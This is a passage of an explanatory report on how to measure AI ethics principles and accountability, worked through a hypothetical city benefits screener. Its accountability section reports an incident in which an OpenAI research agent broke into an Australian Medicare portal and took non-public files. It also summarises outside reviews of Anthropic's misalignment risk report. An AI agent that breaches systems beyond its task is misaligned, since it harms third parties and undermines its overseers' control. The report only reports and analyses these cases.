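The city writes to every flagged applicant to say that a model selected the application, and gives one of five standard reasons, such as "household income". It tested the letter with ten applicants, all fluent readers, and runs a helpline. It has published a two-page summary of the model, but only the city's auditor may see the records of the training data, the past cases from which the model learned.

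Two assessors look at this evidence separately.

| Question | First assessor | Second assessor | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 | 3 | They agree |
| Reasons | 2 | 1 | Is "household income" a reason for this flag or a general remark about the model? |
| Understanding | 3 | 2 | Does a test count if it left out people who read with difficulty? |
| Access | 3 | 1 | Is a summary enough, or does "information" include the training records? |
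| Weighted average, out of 3 | 2.6 | 1.6 | |
| Score, out of 100 | 87 | 53 | |

The first assessor's average is 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6. Dividing by the maximum of 3 gives 87 percent. The second assessor's answers give 1.6, or 53 percent. Both assessors have the facts right and neither is careless, yet their scores differ by a third of the scale. If the city requires at least 60 percent, the screener passes only on the first assessor's score. The weights matter less here, since equal weights would give 92 and 58 percent.

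Better wording would remove some of the disagreement. The city could split the access question into one about the summary and one about the training records, each weighted 10 percent. Both assessors would then score the summary 3 and the records 1. Their totals would be 80 and 60, and the screener would pass both assessments even though the city had not changed the screener itself. If the city gave the records 15 percent and the summary 5, the second assessor's total would be 57 and the screener would fail that assessment again. Clearer questions make assessors more consistent, but they also shift some decisions from the assessors to whoever writes the questions.

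The formula also lets good answers make up for a very bad one. If the city gave applicants no reasons but scored 3 on everything else, it would reach exactly 60 points and pass. That cannot be right when the purpose is to let applicants find out why they were flagged. The AI Ethics Impact Group allows for what it calls "killer" effects, in which a result beyond an agreed limit can override good results elsewhere. The city could adopt a similar rule and fail any screener that scores below 2 on reasons, whatever its total. The first assessor would still pass the system and the second would not, but they would now be arguing about whether "household income" is a proper reason, which matters most to applicants.

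The city could also test the letters more directly by asking a random sample of the 1,200 flagged applicants why the model flagged them and counting how many answer correctly. This would show whether the letters work, including for people who read with difficulty, and would be better evidence than any assessor's opinion of the wording.

### Agreement between assessors

The title of Jordan and colleagues' draft includes the word "reproducibly". To test whether a tool's scores are reproducible, researchers would have several assessors score the same system independently, then compare their answers to each question. The accounts used here of the 2019 tool, the VCIO model, UNESCO's assessment and ethical problem-solving describe no such test. The Bertelsmann Stiftung wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet tried the VCIO model in practice, and in 2024 Corrêa and colleagues had demonstrated their method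 but were still planning to test it fully.

Hladikova and colleagues sent a survey to 40 companies working on autonomous driving in January 2024 to ask whether a related tool, which the researchers had developed, was useful. They received nine responses, two of them incomplete. The respondents found the tool relatable but wanted more detail, more precise instructions and more examples. Nine responses are too few to establish much, but these requests fit the experience with the screener, where vague wording caused much of the difference between the two scores.

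Until someone runs such a test, a city can run a small one by having two people score the system independently. It should keep both sets of answers, because averaging scores of 87 and 53 gives 70, a comfortable pass that neither assessor gave and that hides their disagreement about reasons.

### The case against checklists

*From Shortcut to Sleight of Hand*, a paper by another group at the Edmonton institute, reaches a much more negative conclusion about a similar exercise. In April 2019 the European Commission's expert group published guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI and a checklist to help developers assess their systems. The checklist had yes-or-no questions and no scores. The paper treats the checklist as important because it was likely to influence regulation in Europe and beyond.

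Parson and colleagues summarise the argument that checklists work in aviation because people know how aircraft operate, what usually goes wrong and which values are at stake. AI developers lack that knowledge, so they learn less from a completed list than a pilot does. Many items on the European list were also seriously ambiguous and lacked the explanation needed to interpret them. A company could tick a box and believe a protection was in place when this depended on details of the setting that might change over time.

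The critics also worried about how companies would use the checklist. Managers might hand it to their lawyers, who would look for answers that could be defended later, and nobody else would have to think about the project's ethics. Regulators or judges might then accept the completed checklist as proof that the company had done enough. Above all, the critics doubted that the checklist would ever lead a company to abandon an attractive project because it was too risky. In their view, an ethical filter has to be able to do this at least occasionally.

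Much of this applies to scoring tools as well. Graded answers record partial compliance better than a yes or no, but a number attached to an ambiguous question is still ambiguous, and it looks more exact. Designers can do something about the objection about stopping a project. The most dangerous class in the AI Ethics Impact Group's risk matrix is for uses that should not go ahead. UNESCO rules out social scoring and mass surveillance before the main assessment begins, and for each harm it asks which extreme cases would justify stopping the system immediately. The city would have to name such a case for the screener, perhaps a certain number of evictions among applicants whose claims were correct. Writing it down would make inaction harder to excuse, though it would not guarantee that anyone acts on it.

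Parson and colleagues report that the scoring group defended scores as giving people a concrete starting point for discussing a particular project. The critics also saw value in prompts for discussion. They praised the broader guiding questions in the European guidelines for drawing attention to problems that need sustained thought, but objected to reducing these questions to a list too early.

The screener example gives some support to the scoring group. If the two assessors had only discussed transparency, they might have agreed that the city was doing fairly well. Choosing a number made them notice that they understood "reasons" and "information" differently. But this happened because they scored the system separately and compared their answers. If the city had asked only the first assessor, it would have filed a score of 87 and probably not discussed the matter again, as the critics feared.

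## Which principles already have measures

Before writing its own questions, a city could look for measures that researchers have already published. The review by Rismani and colleagues covers 791 measures. Nearly half concern fairness, while seven of the eleven principles together account for about a tenth.

### What the review counted

The reviewers took their eleven principles from the survey by Jobin and colleagues. They searched the publications of two large computing societies, ACM and IEEE, for papers that proposed or applied a measure of any of these principles. They tried 108 search queries and kept 22, which returned 1,677 papers dated between January 2017 and August 2023. They found another 310 papers in reference lists, some from as early as 2011, and three experts suggested 40 more. They read 593 papers in full and kept 257, many of which contained several measures. They stopped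 collecting papers in February 2024.

Fairness accounts for 46.4 percent of the measures, transparency for 21.1 percent, privacy for 14.2 percent and trust for 10.6 percent. The remaining tenth covers autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence, responsibility, sustainability, dignity and solidarity. A few measures fall under more than one principle.

These shares do not match what organisations say they value. In Jobin and colleagues' survey, more than twice as many guidelines mentioned responsibility as trust, yet trust has more measures than the seven neglected principles combined. Convenience probably explains part of the pattern. A researcher with a dataset and a model can calculate a fairness metric without studying users, whereas every measure of dignity, autonomy or solidarity in the review concerns how people interact with a system. But nearly all the measures of trust also concern that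 interaction, so convenience cannot explain all of it.

The search may also have affected the counts. *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems* (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team tried 20 queries for fairness and only 5 for responsibility. The team also acknowledges that a search of computing research may miss measures from policy and the social sciences. A low count therefore shows that computing researchers have published little on a principle, and other fields may have more.

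### How good the measures are

Most of the measures test one part of a system in isolation. Of these measures, 57.3 percent assess the model and 42.6 percent assess its output, with some assessing both. Only a quarter cover how people interact with the output. For the benefits screener, a test of the model would not show how long investigators take to clear a correct claim, and it is this wait that hurts the applicant.

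Fairness accounts for most of the 27 percent of measures that come with a criterion for interpreting the result. These fairness criteria require some kind of equality between groups. Exact equality is rarely feasible, so practitioners use rules of thumb, such as requiring the disadvantaged group's selection rate to be at least 80 percent of the most advantaged group's. The screener passes this test if "selection" means not being flagged, because it leaves 80 percent of group B and 90 percent of group A unflagged, a ratio of 0.89. But it still flags group B twice as often as group A. The criteria for transparency are vaguer. For example, one is that good explanations should be "stable", but it includes no threshold for stability.

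The HONEST score is the proportion of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive content. It does not measure who read them or what effect they had, which illustrates the gap Rismani and colleagues found between measurements and the harms that users experience. Many measures also describe a single moment. No paper discussed using its measure for long-term monitoring, although a few environmental studies tracked energy use over time. Rent arrears build up over weeks, so a single test before launch would not detect them.

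### Privacy

One common measure of privacy is unusually exact. Differential privacy is a property of a procedure that adds randomness when it publishes statistics or trains a model. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. Lower values mean stronger privacy. If δ is zero, one person's record can raise the probability of a result by at most about 11 percent when ε is 0.1, but can multiply it by up to about 148 when ε is 5.

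Suppose the city wants to know how many applicants have ever hidden income. Each applicant tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the applicant tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails. Applicants who have hidden income say yes with probability 3/4, and those who have not say yes with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. No single answer proves whether an applicant has hidden income, but the city can still estimate the total from the share who say yes. If 20 percent of applicants have hidden income, about 35 percent will say yes.

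Differential privacy does not need an observable sign, because a mathematician can prove its limit on privacy loss, ε, before any data leaks. It also has an agreed definition, but that definition covers only this technical property, not privacy as a whole. If an applicant objects to the city asking about hidden income at all, for example, ε has no bearing on the objection. There is no agreed threshold for ε, because weak protection exposes people and very strong protection can make the data useless. ε also does not measure how a leak would affect the person concerned.

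### Sustainability

Of the 17 sustainability measures in the review, 15 cover the full system, which is rare for other principles. A typical one is energy per decision, which is the power a computer draws divided by the number of decisions it makes per second. If the city's server draws 300 watts and scores ten applications a second, each application takes 30 joules, and a year's 10,000 applications take about 0.083 kilowatt-hours. If the local electricity emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that comes to about 33 grams a year. Training the model and making the hardware would add to the total.

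Energy use has a clear definition and a meter can record it, so two of the four problems don't apply. The problem of tracing a number to a harm applies only partly, because climate science connects total emissions with damage, though nobody can connect the screener's 33 grams with a particular person's loss. There is still no agreed threshold for how much energy a benefits decision may use.

An easy measure is of little use if the people who hold the data don't publish it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored reports on general-purpose AI models from 0 to 3 for how much detail they gave about seven kinds of social impact. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. These scores reflect the detail of the reporting, not the quality of the tests. Developers' reporting on environmental impact dropped sharply after the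 third quarter of 2023. One developer said in an interview that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Outsiders cannot easily estimate emissions themselves, because emissions depend on where a data centre is, and some operators won't disclose even a zip code.

Reuel and colleagues attribute the sparse reporting on privacy to a lack of reliable methods, which is surprising because the review of computing papers found 112 privacy measures. Many of those measures may suit a table of personal records better than a model trained on a large part of the web.

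### Transparency

Many transparency measures test explanations of a model's decisions. A fidelity score shows how much a model's performance drops when a tester hides the features listed as influential in an explanation. Suppose household income is listed as the screener's main reason for flagging people. The screener currently finds 600 wrong claims among its 1,200 flags. If it finds only 450 with income hidden, income probably did matter. If it still finds 600, the screener may hardly use income, or another feature may carry the same information.

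This provides an observable sign of transparency, but transparency still has no agreed definition. An explanation can describe the model accurately even when the applicant can't understand it, so other researchers ask people whether they understand a decision.

Transparency can also mean disclosure by companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual assessment of companies that develop general-purpose models, reports that their average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 index covered some companies for the first time and, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, was the first edition to change the indicators. A provider could score well on such an index even if its customers gave applicants no reasons.

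### Dignity

Researchers usually measure dignity by asking people how a decision made them feel. Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, had 478 North American adults imagine being patients in two or three short scenarios. In each, a health professional or an AI app either diagnosed an illness or decided who would get a kidney or a ventilator. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how far the decision-maker had treated them with dignity and how far it had treated them like an object. Answers to the items on each scale were consistent, with reliability coefficients of 0.85 and 0.89 out of 1.

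People felt more like objects when an AI app made the decision. But for kidneys and ventilators, ratings of dignified treatment depended more on the outcome than on whether a human or the app decided. When a human decided, the average rating was 3.55 among people who received the resource and 3.06 among those who did not. When the app decided, the averages were 3.37 and 2.80. The differences between human and AI decisions were not statistically significant.

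If the city used such a scale, low ratings from flagged applicants would therefore partly reflect the missing money. The city could compare their ratings with those of applicants whom caseworkers had selected for investigation before it bought the model, since those applicants also had to wait. The study's participants only imagined their situation, so real applicants might react differently.

The scale provides an observable sign of something the city's records don't show. It may also measure harm more directly than an energy meter or a fidelity score does, because feeling humiliated is itself a bad experience. But it doesn't settle what dignity means. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* distinguishes dignity as intrinsic worth, which nobody can lose, from dignity as a status that humiliation can lower. On the first view, a violation means treating people as if they lacked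 that worth, which can happen without their feeling insulted. There is also no agreed average rating at which a city should switch off its screener.

### Newer measures of autonomy

The review includes some measures of autonomy, such as whether people feel in control and how often they follow an AI system's suggestions. Since the review ended, researchers have developed more ambitious measures for chatbots. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they regard as supporting human agency, including asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. Each behaviour has 500 simulated requests. A second language model scores each answer, starting from 10 points and deducting points for faults on a list. For example, a chatbot loses 7 points if it gives the full solution to a student who asked only for guidance.

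The definition behind these precise scores is open to dispute. A chatbot loses points if it agrees to be a user's romantic partner, on the grounds that such relationships can lead to dependence. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5 percent on this behaviour and the later Claude 4 Sonnet 12.7 percent. Someone who thinks adults should be free to choose an AI companion could see that drop as a gain in autonomy. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge such disagreement and discourage treating the benchmark as an objective measure of agency. When 468 people assessed a sample of the answers, individual raters agreed only weakly with the average of the others (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some raters may have rushed or lacked the necessary knowledge, but they may also disagree about what supports autonomy.

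*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses 1.5 million real conversations from a week on Claude.ai in December 2025. Its estimates imply that about 76 in every 100,000 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. It also covers signs that disempowerment had happened, which were rarer. Measuring these signs comes closer to measuring harm, but conversation logs don't record how the user's life went afterwards.

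Neither method would help much with the benefits screener, because applicants never talk to it. The older measure of how often people follow a system's suggestions would work better for the caseworkers, but a caseworker who acts on every flag may be deferring to the model or just following city policy.

### Two puzzles

| Principle | What researchers measure | Where they measure it | What is missing |
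|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Differences between groups in outcomes, errors or representation | Mostly the model and its output | Agreement on which differences matter |
| Transparency | Fidelity of explanations, users' understanding, company disclosure | Model, output, users and companies | A standard for a good enough explanation |
| Privacy | Limits on what data can reveal, success of simulated attacks | Mostly the data, also the model | An agreed limit, and a test of whether to collect the data |
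| Trust | What users say about a system and how they behave | Users' interaction with the output | Whether the system deserves the trust |
| Sustainability | Energy use and emissions | Mostly the full system | Regular disclosure and an agreed limit |
| Autonomy | Sense of control, reliance on advice, chatbot behaviour | Users' interaction with the output | Agreement on what supports autonomy |
| Dignity | Whether people feel respected or treated as objects | Users' interaction with the output | A way to separate treatment from outcome |
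| Responsibility, including accountability | A few properties, such as changes in incoming data | Parts of the AI system | The organisation around the system |

Fairness has by far the most measures, yet assessors still struggle to operationalise bias. This difficulty may explain why there are so many measures, since researchers who disagree about what fairness requires will devise different metrics. These metrics can conflict when applied to the same system, so a city with hundreds to choose from still needs a reason to choose one.

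Computing papers contain few measures of accountability, although organisations count many things under that name, such as how many complaints they answer on time. Jobin and colleagues' list places accountability under responsibility, and one paper that the reviewers coded under responsibility is about detecting when the data reaching an image classifier has drifted from what it was built for. Detecting drift is useful, but it does not identify anyone who must answer for a wrong decision. The reviewers sorted measures by five parts of an AI system (data, model, output, interaction with users and the full system), whereas evidence of accountability is more likely to be in a city's complaint files and the minutes of its oversight committee.

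## Measuring accountability

An assessor can use complaint files and committee minutes to check whether anyone had to answer for the benefits screener, but needs a precise definition of accountability to know what to look for. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) offers one, developed to examine how anyone could establish that the European Union lacked accountability. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing a thorough description of the screener does not by itself make a city accountable in this sense, because readers may have no power to question the city or make it change anything.

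Official guidance is often less specific. The European Commission's expert group, as quoted in PANELFIT's *Accountability*, asks organisations to put "mechanisms" in place to ensure accountability. An assessor following this could count mechanisms without knowing what they should achieve.

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, also think people define the term too imprecisely. They say accountability requires recognition of the forum's authority, the ability to interrogate the actor, and limits on power. They also distinguish four goals of an accountability scheme: compliance, reporting, oversight and enforcement. Policy-makers tend to favour some of these goals over others, so a scheme can do well at reporting without achieving any enforcement.

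| Part | What the city can count | What the count can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Stages of the screener's life that have a named owner | Whether the owner has the power to change anything |
| Forum | Committee meetings, members from outside the benefits office | Whether members depend on the city for their posts |
| Duty to explain | Complete logs, published documents, days taken to report an incident | Whether the explanation is true |
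| Questioning | Questions asked, records requested and released | Questions that nobody knew to ask |
| Judgement | Audits finished, appeals heard | How strict the standard was |
| Consequences | Decisions reversed, changes made, penalties imposed | Whether they were enough, and whether the threat of them changed anyone's conduct |

Even the forum and the actor take some care to identify. Bovens (2005) allows the forum to be the general public, God, or a person's own conscience, but an assessor needs a forum that keeps records of its proceedings. The actor is hard to identify because so many people contribute to an AI system. In the invented city, the provider built the model, a manager decided how many applications it should flag, and caseworkers act on the flags. The city could name an owner for each stage and still have nobody who answers for the delayed payments to the 600 people with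 correct claims.

### A catalogue of accountability metrics

Computing researchers have published few measures of responsibility, but standards, government guidance and company documents contain more material. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 40 academic studies and 24 of these non-academic sources. It divided accountability into responsibility (who answers to whom), auditability (what they answer for, with evidence) and redressability (how they put things right), and arrived at eleven process metrics. These measure whether an organisation follows particular procedures, such as assigning roles, training staff, recording where data came from or holding audits.

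Process metrics cover the procedure itself, resource metrics cover what the organisation needs to carry it out, and product metrics cover the evidence it produces. For auditing, the process is a schedule of internal and external audits before launch, after launch and after any incident. The resources include published guidelines for auditors, and the products are audit reports and certificates. For logging, the process is to record what users enter, how the system responds, what goes wrong and who changes the settings, and the product is the log.

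Separating these three is useful because an organisation can easily have one without the others. A city might own documentation software, for example, but never have used it to document a system. Products are the best evidence of the three because an assessor can check whether they exist, for instance by asking to see last year's audit report.

Most of the metrics are yes-or-no questions. Xia and colleagues regard these as a first step and list qualitative points to consider alongside each one. Graded answers like those in the VCIO model would be an improvement, but the catalogue would still be unbalanced, because nine of its eleven process metrics concern who is in charge and what the records contain. The other two concern redress, but neither counts the people who received a remedy. They are incident reporting and response, and built-in redundancy, meaning spare components that take over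 when something fails.

### What a reporting deadline measures

Legislators have also set numerical requirements for some of these procedures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers of the most advanced AI models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes an Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028.

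Each of these laws sets a deadline for reporting incidents, whereas most published measures of ethical principles come without a threshold. Anyone who knows when a developer discovered an incident and when it reported the incident can check whether it met the deadline. Two states chose 72 hours and 15 days for much the same duty, which suggests that the deadlines have little scientific basis, but even a somewhat arbitrary deadline is easier to enforce than a duty to report "promptly".

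A recent case shows what the deadlines would and would not have caught. In June 2026 OpenAI researchers asked an internal AI agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has found evidence that it reached personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

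| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
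| 19 September | News reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |

The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI sent the email at least 29 days after documenting the breach. If the two American deadlines had applied from 12 August, New York's would have expired on 15 August and California's on 27 August.

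New York's law was not yet in force, and SB 53 probably would not cover a break-in at a statistics portal, because it defines critical incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk. A regulator could therefore have correctly recorded no late reports under SB 53.

The longer delay came before 12 August. For up to 54 days OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and a deadline that starts at discovery does not count this time. Such a deadline also slightly favours a developer that seldom looks, because it finds less to report. OpenAI found the breach only by searching back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted in Information Age. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar delay at the company, which develops the Claude models. A search of about 141,000 transcripts missed an incident from January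 2026, and staff found the overlooked transcripts in August while assembling material for an outside evaluator.

An assessor should therefore record how long the organisation took to discover the event, how long it then took to report it, and how thoroughly it searched. The Anthropic case also suggests that having to show records to an outsider can lead an organisation to uncover problems before the outsider asks any questions.

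Where the report goes also matters. OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody dealt with the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. A log of notifications would record 10 September as the date of notice, although nobody in a position to question OpenAI knew about the breach that day.

### Counting audits in New York City

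New York City's Local Law 144 provides the best evidence on what happens when a legislature requires audits. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool in hiring or promotion has had to have a bias audit less than a year old, publish information about the audit and notify the people concerned. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two audits of very different depth would therefore both count as bias audits under the law.

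For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3 percent). These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tool. An employer without an audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law, and nobody outside the company can tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

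The published audits are also hard to interpret because, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out, the law does not require an employer to act on a disparity that its audit finds. The employer could publish a report showing that its tool rejects one group far more often than another, keep using the tool, and still comply with the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced Local Law 144. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the responsible city department had found one. The department's count, which would have looked like a good record before the audit, seems to have reflected how hard it looked for breaches more than how well the companies complied.

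DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists faults including inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records and poor checks of the bias audits. Even if handled well, complaints would have been a weak signal, because applicants who do not know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. The department accepted most of the recommendations.

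Another state audit, in 2026, examined the city government's own AI and found that the city relied on its agencies to report which tools they used, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesman responded that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. That increase could mean that agencies were reporting more fully or that they had bought more tools, so it can't be used to estimate how many are missing from the list.

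### Disclosure and outside review

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures one part of accountability, the duty to explain. In 2025 its researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies that wrote their own reports for the index and spent longer discussing them with the researchers did considerably better, so the scores partly reflect how much work each company put in. That work is fair to count as part of explaining oneself to outsiders, but a low score does not prove that a company had more to hide.

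The newly included companies cannot explain the whole fall in the average since 2024, because six companies that were scored in both years lost points, from 2 at Amazon to 37 at Mistral. The changed indicators may explain much of the rest. Some of the decline is certainly real, since AI21 Labs, one of the three top scorers, disclosed its energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* ranks five of the largest developers in the middle and suggests that such companies may want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. If so, publishing a ranking puts some pressure on companies near the bottom and hardly any on the others.

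To question and judge an AI developer, a forum must know the subject. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has taken on something like this role for Anthropic. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims nobody intended. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

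If an assessor's checklist covered only whether outsiders had reviewed a company's risk assessment and whether they agreed with it, Anthropic would get a yes on both items. The checklist would not record why the reviewers agreed, and their reason will hold only until the models become more capable.

The terms of the October review matter as much as its verdict. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came two weeks later, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had much greater access this time, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Judging openness by the number of redactions would therefore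 favor the earlier review, even though METR had seen far less for it.

Greater access also allowed more specific criticism. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

There are two good objections to treating such reviews as accountability. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could verify. Anthropic's report makes numbered claims, but one of them is that a severe form of misalignment is "very unlikely", and there is no accepted test for that. The forum can question the company, but it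 has no agreed standard for judging the answers.

The other objection is about power. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about authority seems right, and it means that at least one of Novelli and colleagues' conditions is missing. But "no" is too strong an answer. Anthropic came across the January incident while preparing transcripts for METR. METR can also question the company and publish judgements that regulators can use, though it depends on others to impose consequences.

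### Five indicators for the benefits screener

The invented city scores the screener's accountability on five indicators. Each earns 2 points if the city fully meets the standard, 1 if it partly does and 0 if it does not. Each year, 150 of the 1,200 flagged applicants appeal, which here means asking for payment to restart before the investigation ends.

| Standard for full marks | First year | Points | Second year | Points |
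|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named official answers for the screener | Head of benefits | 2 | Head of benefits | 2 |
| The log shows the model version, the reason and the caseworker for every flag | 1,080 of 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 of 1,200 | 2 |
| An independent auditor reports in public every year | Report kept private | 1 | Report published | 2 |
| The oversight committee hears of every serious fault within 15 days | 3 of 4 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
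| The city decides every appeal within 30 days | 120 of 150 | 1 | 150 of 150 | 2 |
| **Total out of 10** | | **6** | | **10** |

Two assessors would probably agree on nearly all of these points, whereas they agreed less about transparency. The indicators also have some practical value, because the log entries missing in the first year concerned 120 people whose flags nobody could have reconstructed.

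In the first year 45 of the 150 appeals succeeded, and in the second year none did. Appeals officers had been telephoning applicants and checking their payslips, which made 30 of the decisions late. To meet the deadline, the head of benefits told them to check only whether the model had processed the application's data correctly. The model always had, so they quickly rejected every appeal.

Investigators later found that 90 of the 150 people who appealed in the second year had correct claims. All 90 lost their appeals and waited the full time for their money. This is on page 30 of the auditor's report, and the city earned its 2 points for publishing that report.

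The success rate of appeals is hard to interpret on its own. A low rate may mean that the flags are sound or that the appeals are a sham, and a high rate may mean that the appeals work or that the model performs badly. Because an investigation follows each flag, the city can also check how many people whose claims turned out to be correct had won their appeals. In the first year, 90 of the people who appealed had correct claims, including all 45 who won, so the process upheld the appeals of half of them, compared with none in the second year.

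This is a much better measure, but adding it as a sixth indicator would still leave the second-year screener with 10 points out of 12. It also covers only people who appealed, which leaves out another 510 applicants with correct claims. The city's files don't show whether these applicants thought an appeal was hopeless or had never heard of the procedure.

### Why consequences are the weak point

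Named owners, logs, audits and reporting times leave dated records, so an assessor can measure them fairly well. Questioning and judgement also leave records, but someone who understands the subject has to read them, because the number of questions a committee asked is a poor guide to whether it asked the right ones. Consequences are harder to measure than either, and better record-keeping would solve only part of the problem.

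A count of penalties is an ambiguous measure of accountability. If the oversight committee has never ordered the city to suspend the screener, the city may have behaved well because it knew that the committee would act, or it may have learned that the committee never does. To tell which, an assessor would have to look at how the city responded when the committee objected, and that may happen only once or twice in several years.

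It can also be unclear who bears the consequences. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that after the Medicare breach, Albanese ordered an urgent review and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police. The results Information Age had listed by December were a government taskforce, a rapid review by government agencies and a stronger case for AI safety legislation in 2027. Most of this was work for the Australian government. A law passed in 2027 might be the most important consequence, but it would apply to every other developer as well as OpenAI, and nobody could say how much of it was due to this breach.

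There is also no agreed standard for how severe a consequence should be. The RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so its maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2 percent of any such developer's annual revenue. Some would call that trivial. Others would reply that the publicity does more harm than the fine, which is plausible for a company that sells to the public but less so for a city department whose applicants cannot apply elsewhere.

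For the screener, the most useful record would be a list of every adverse finding by the auditor, the committee or an appeals officer, with what the city changed as a result, who decided and how long it took. In the second year, the list would have one important entry, the auditor's finding that people with correct claims were losing their appeals, and it would show no change by the city in response.

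## Assessing a system's effect on human rights

In the benefits screener's second year, 90 people with correct claims appealed and lost. A human rights assessor would ask what the law entitled those people to and how seriously the city interfered with it. Human rights are entitlements that every person has in law. EU lawyers call the rights in the EU's Charter "fundamental rights", and the two sets largely overlap.

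Assessors now usually work in five steps. They describe the system and its use, find the rights it could affect, rate the effect on each right, plan measures to reduce the harm, and rate the risk that remains. Organisations use the ratings to decide which harms to deal with first, so most disagreement about method is about how to rate.

### The UN test of severity

*Fundamental rights impact assessments*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), traces these assessments partly to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, companies should find out how their work could harm people's rights and, if they cannot deal with every harm at once, start with the most severe.

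The severity of a harm depends on its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it reaches) and its irremediability (the limits on restoring those people to their previous position). A harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone. In the invented city, the wait for money has the wider scope because it reaches 600 people with correct claims. If one of them loses a flat, the scope is tiny, but the harm is graver and much harder to undo, so the city could not dismiss it as a single case.

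The UN test helps a company rank harms, but it has no fixed levels, so two assessors can both call a harm grave and mean different things. Later methods added defined levels.

### Four levels for each right

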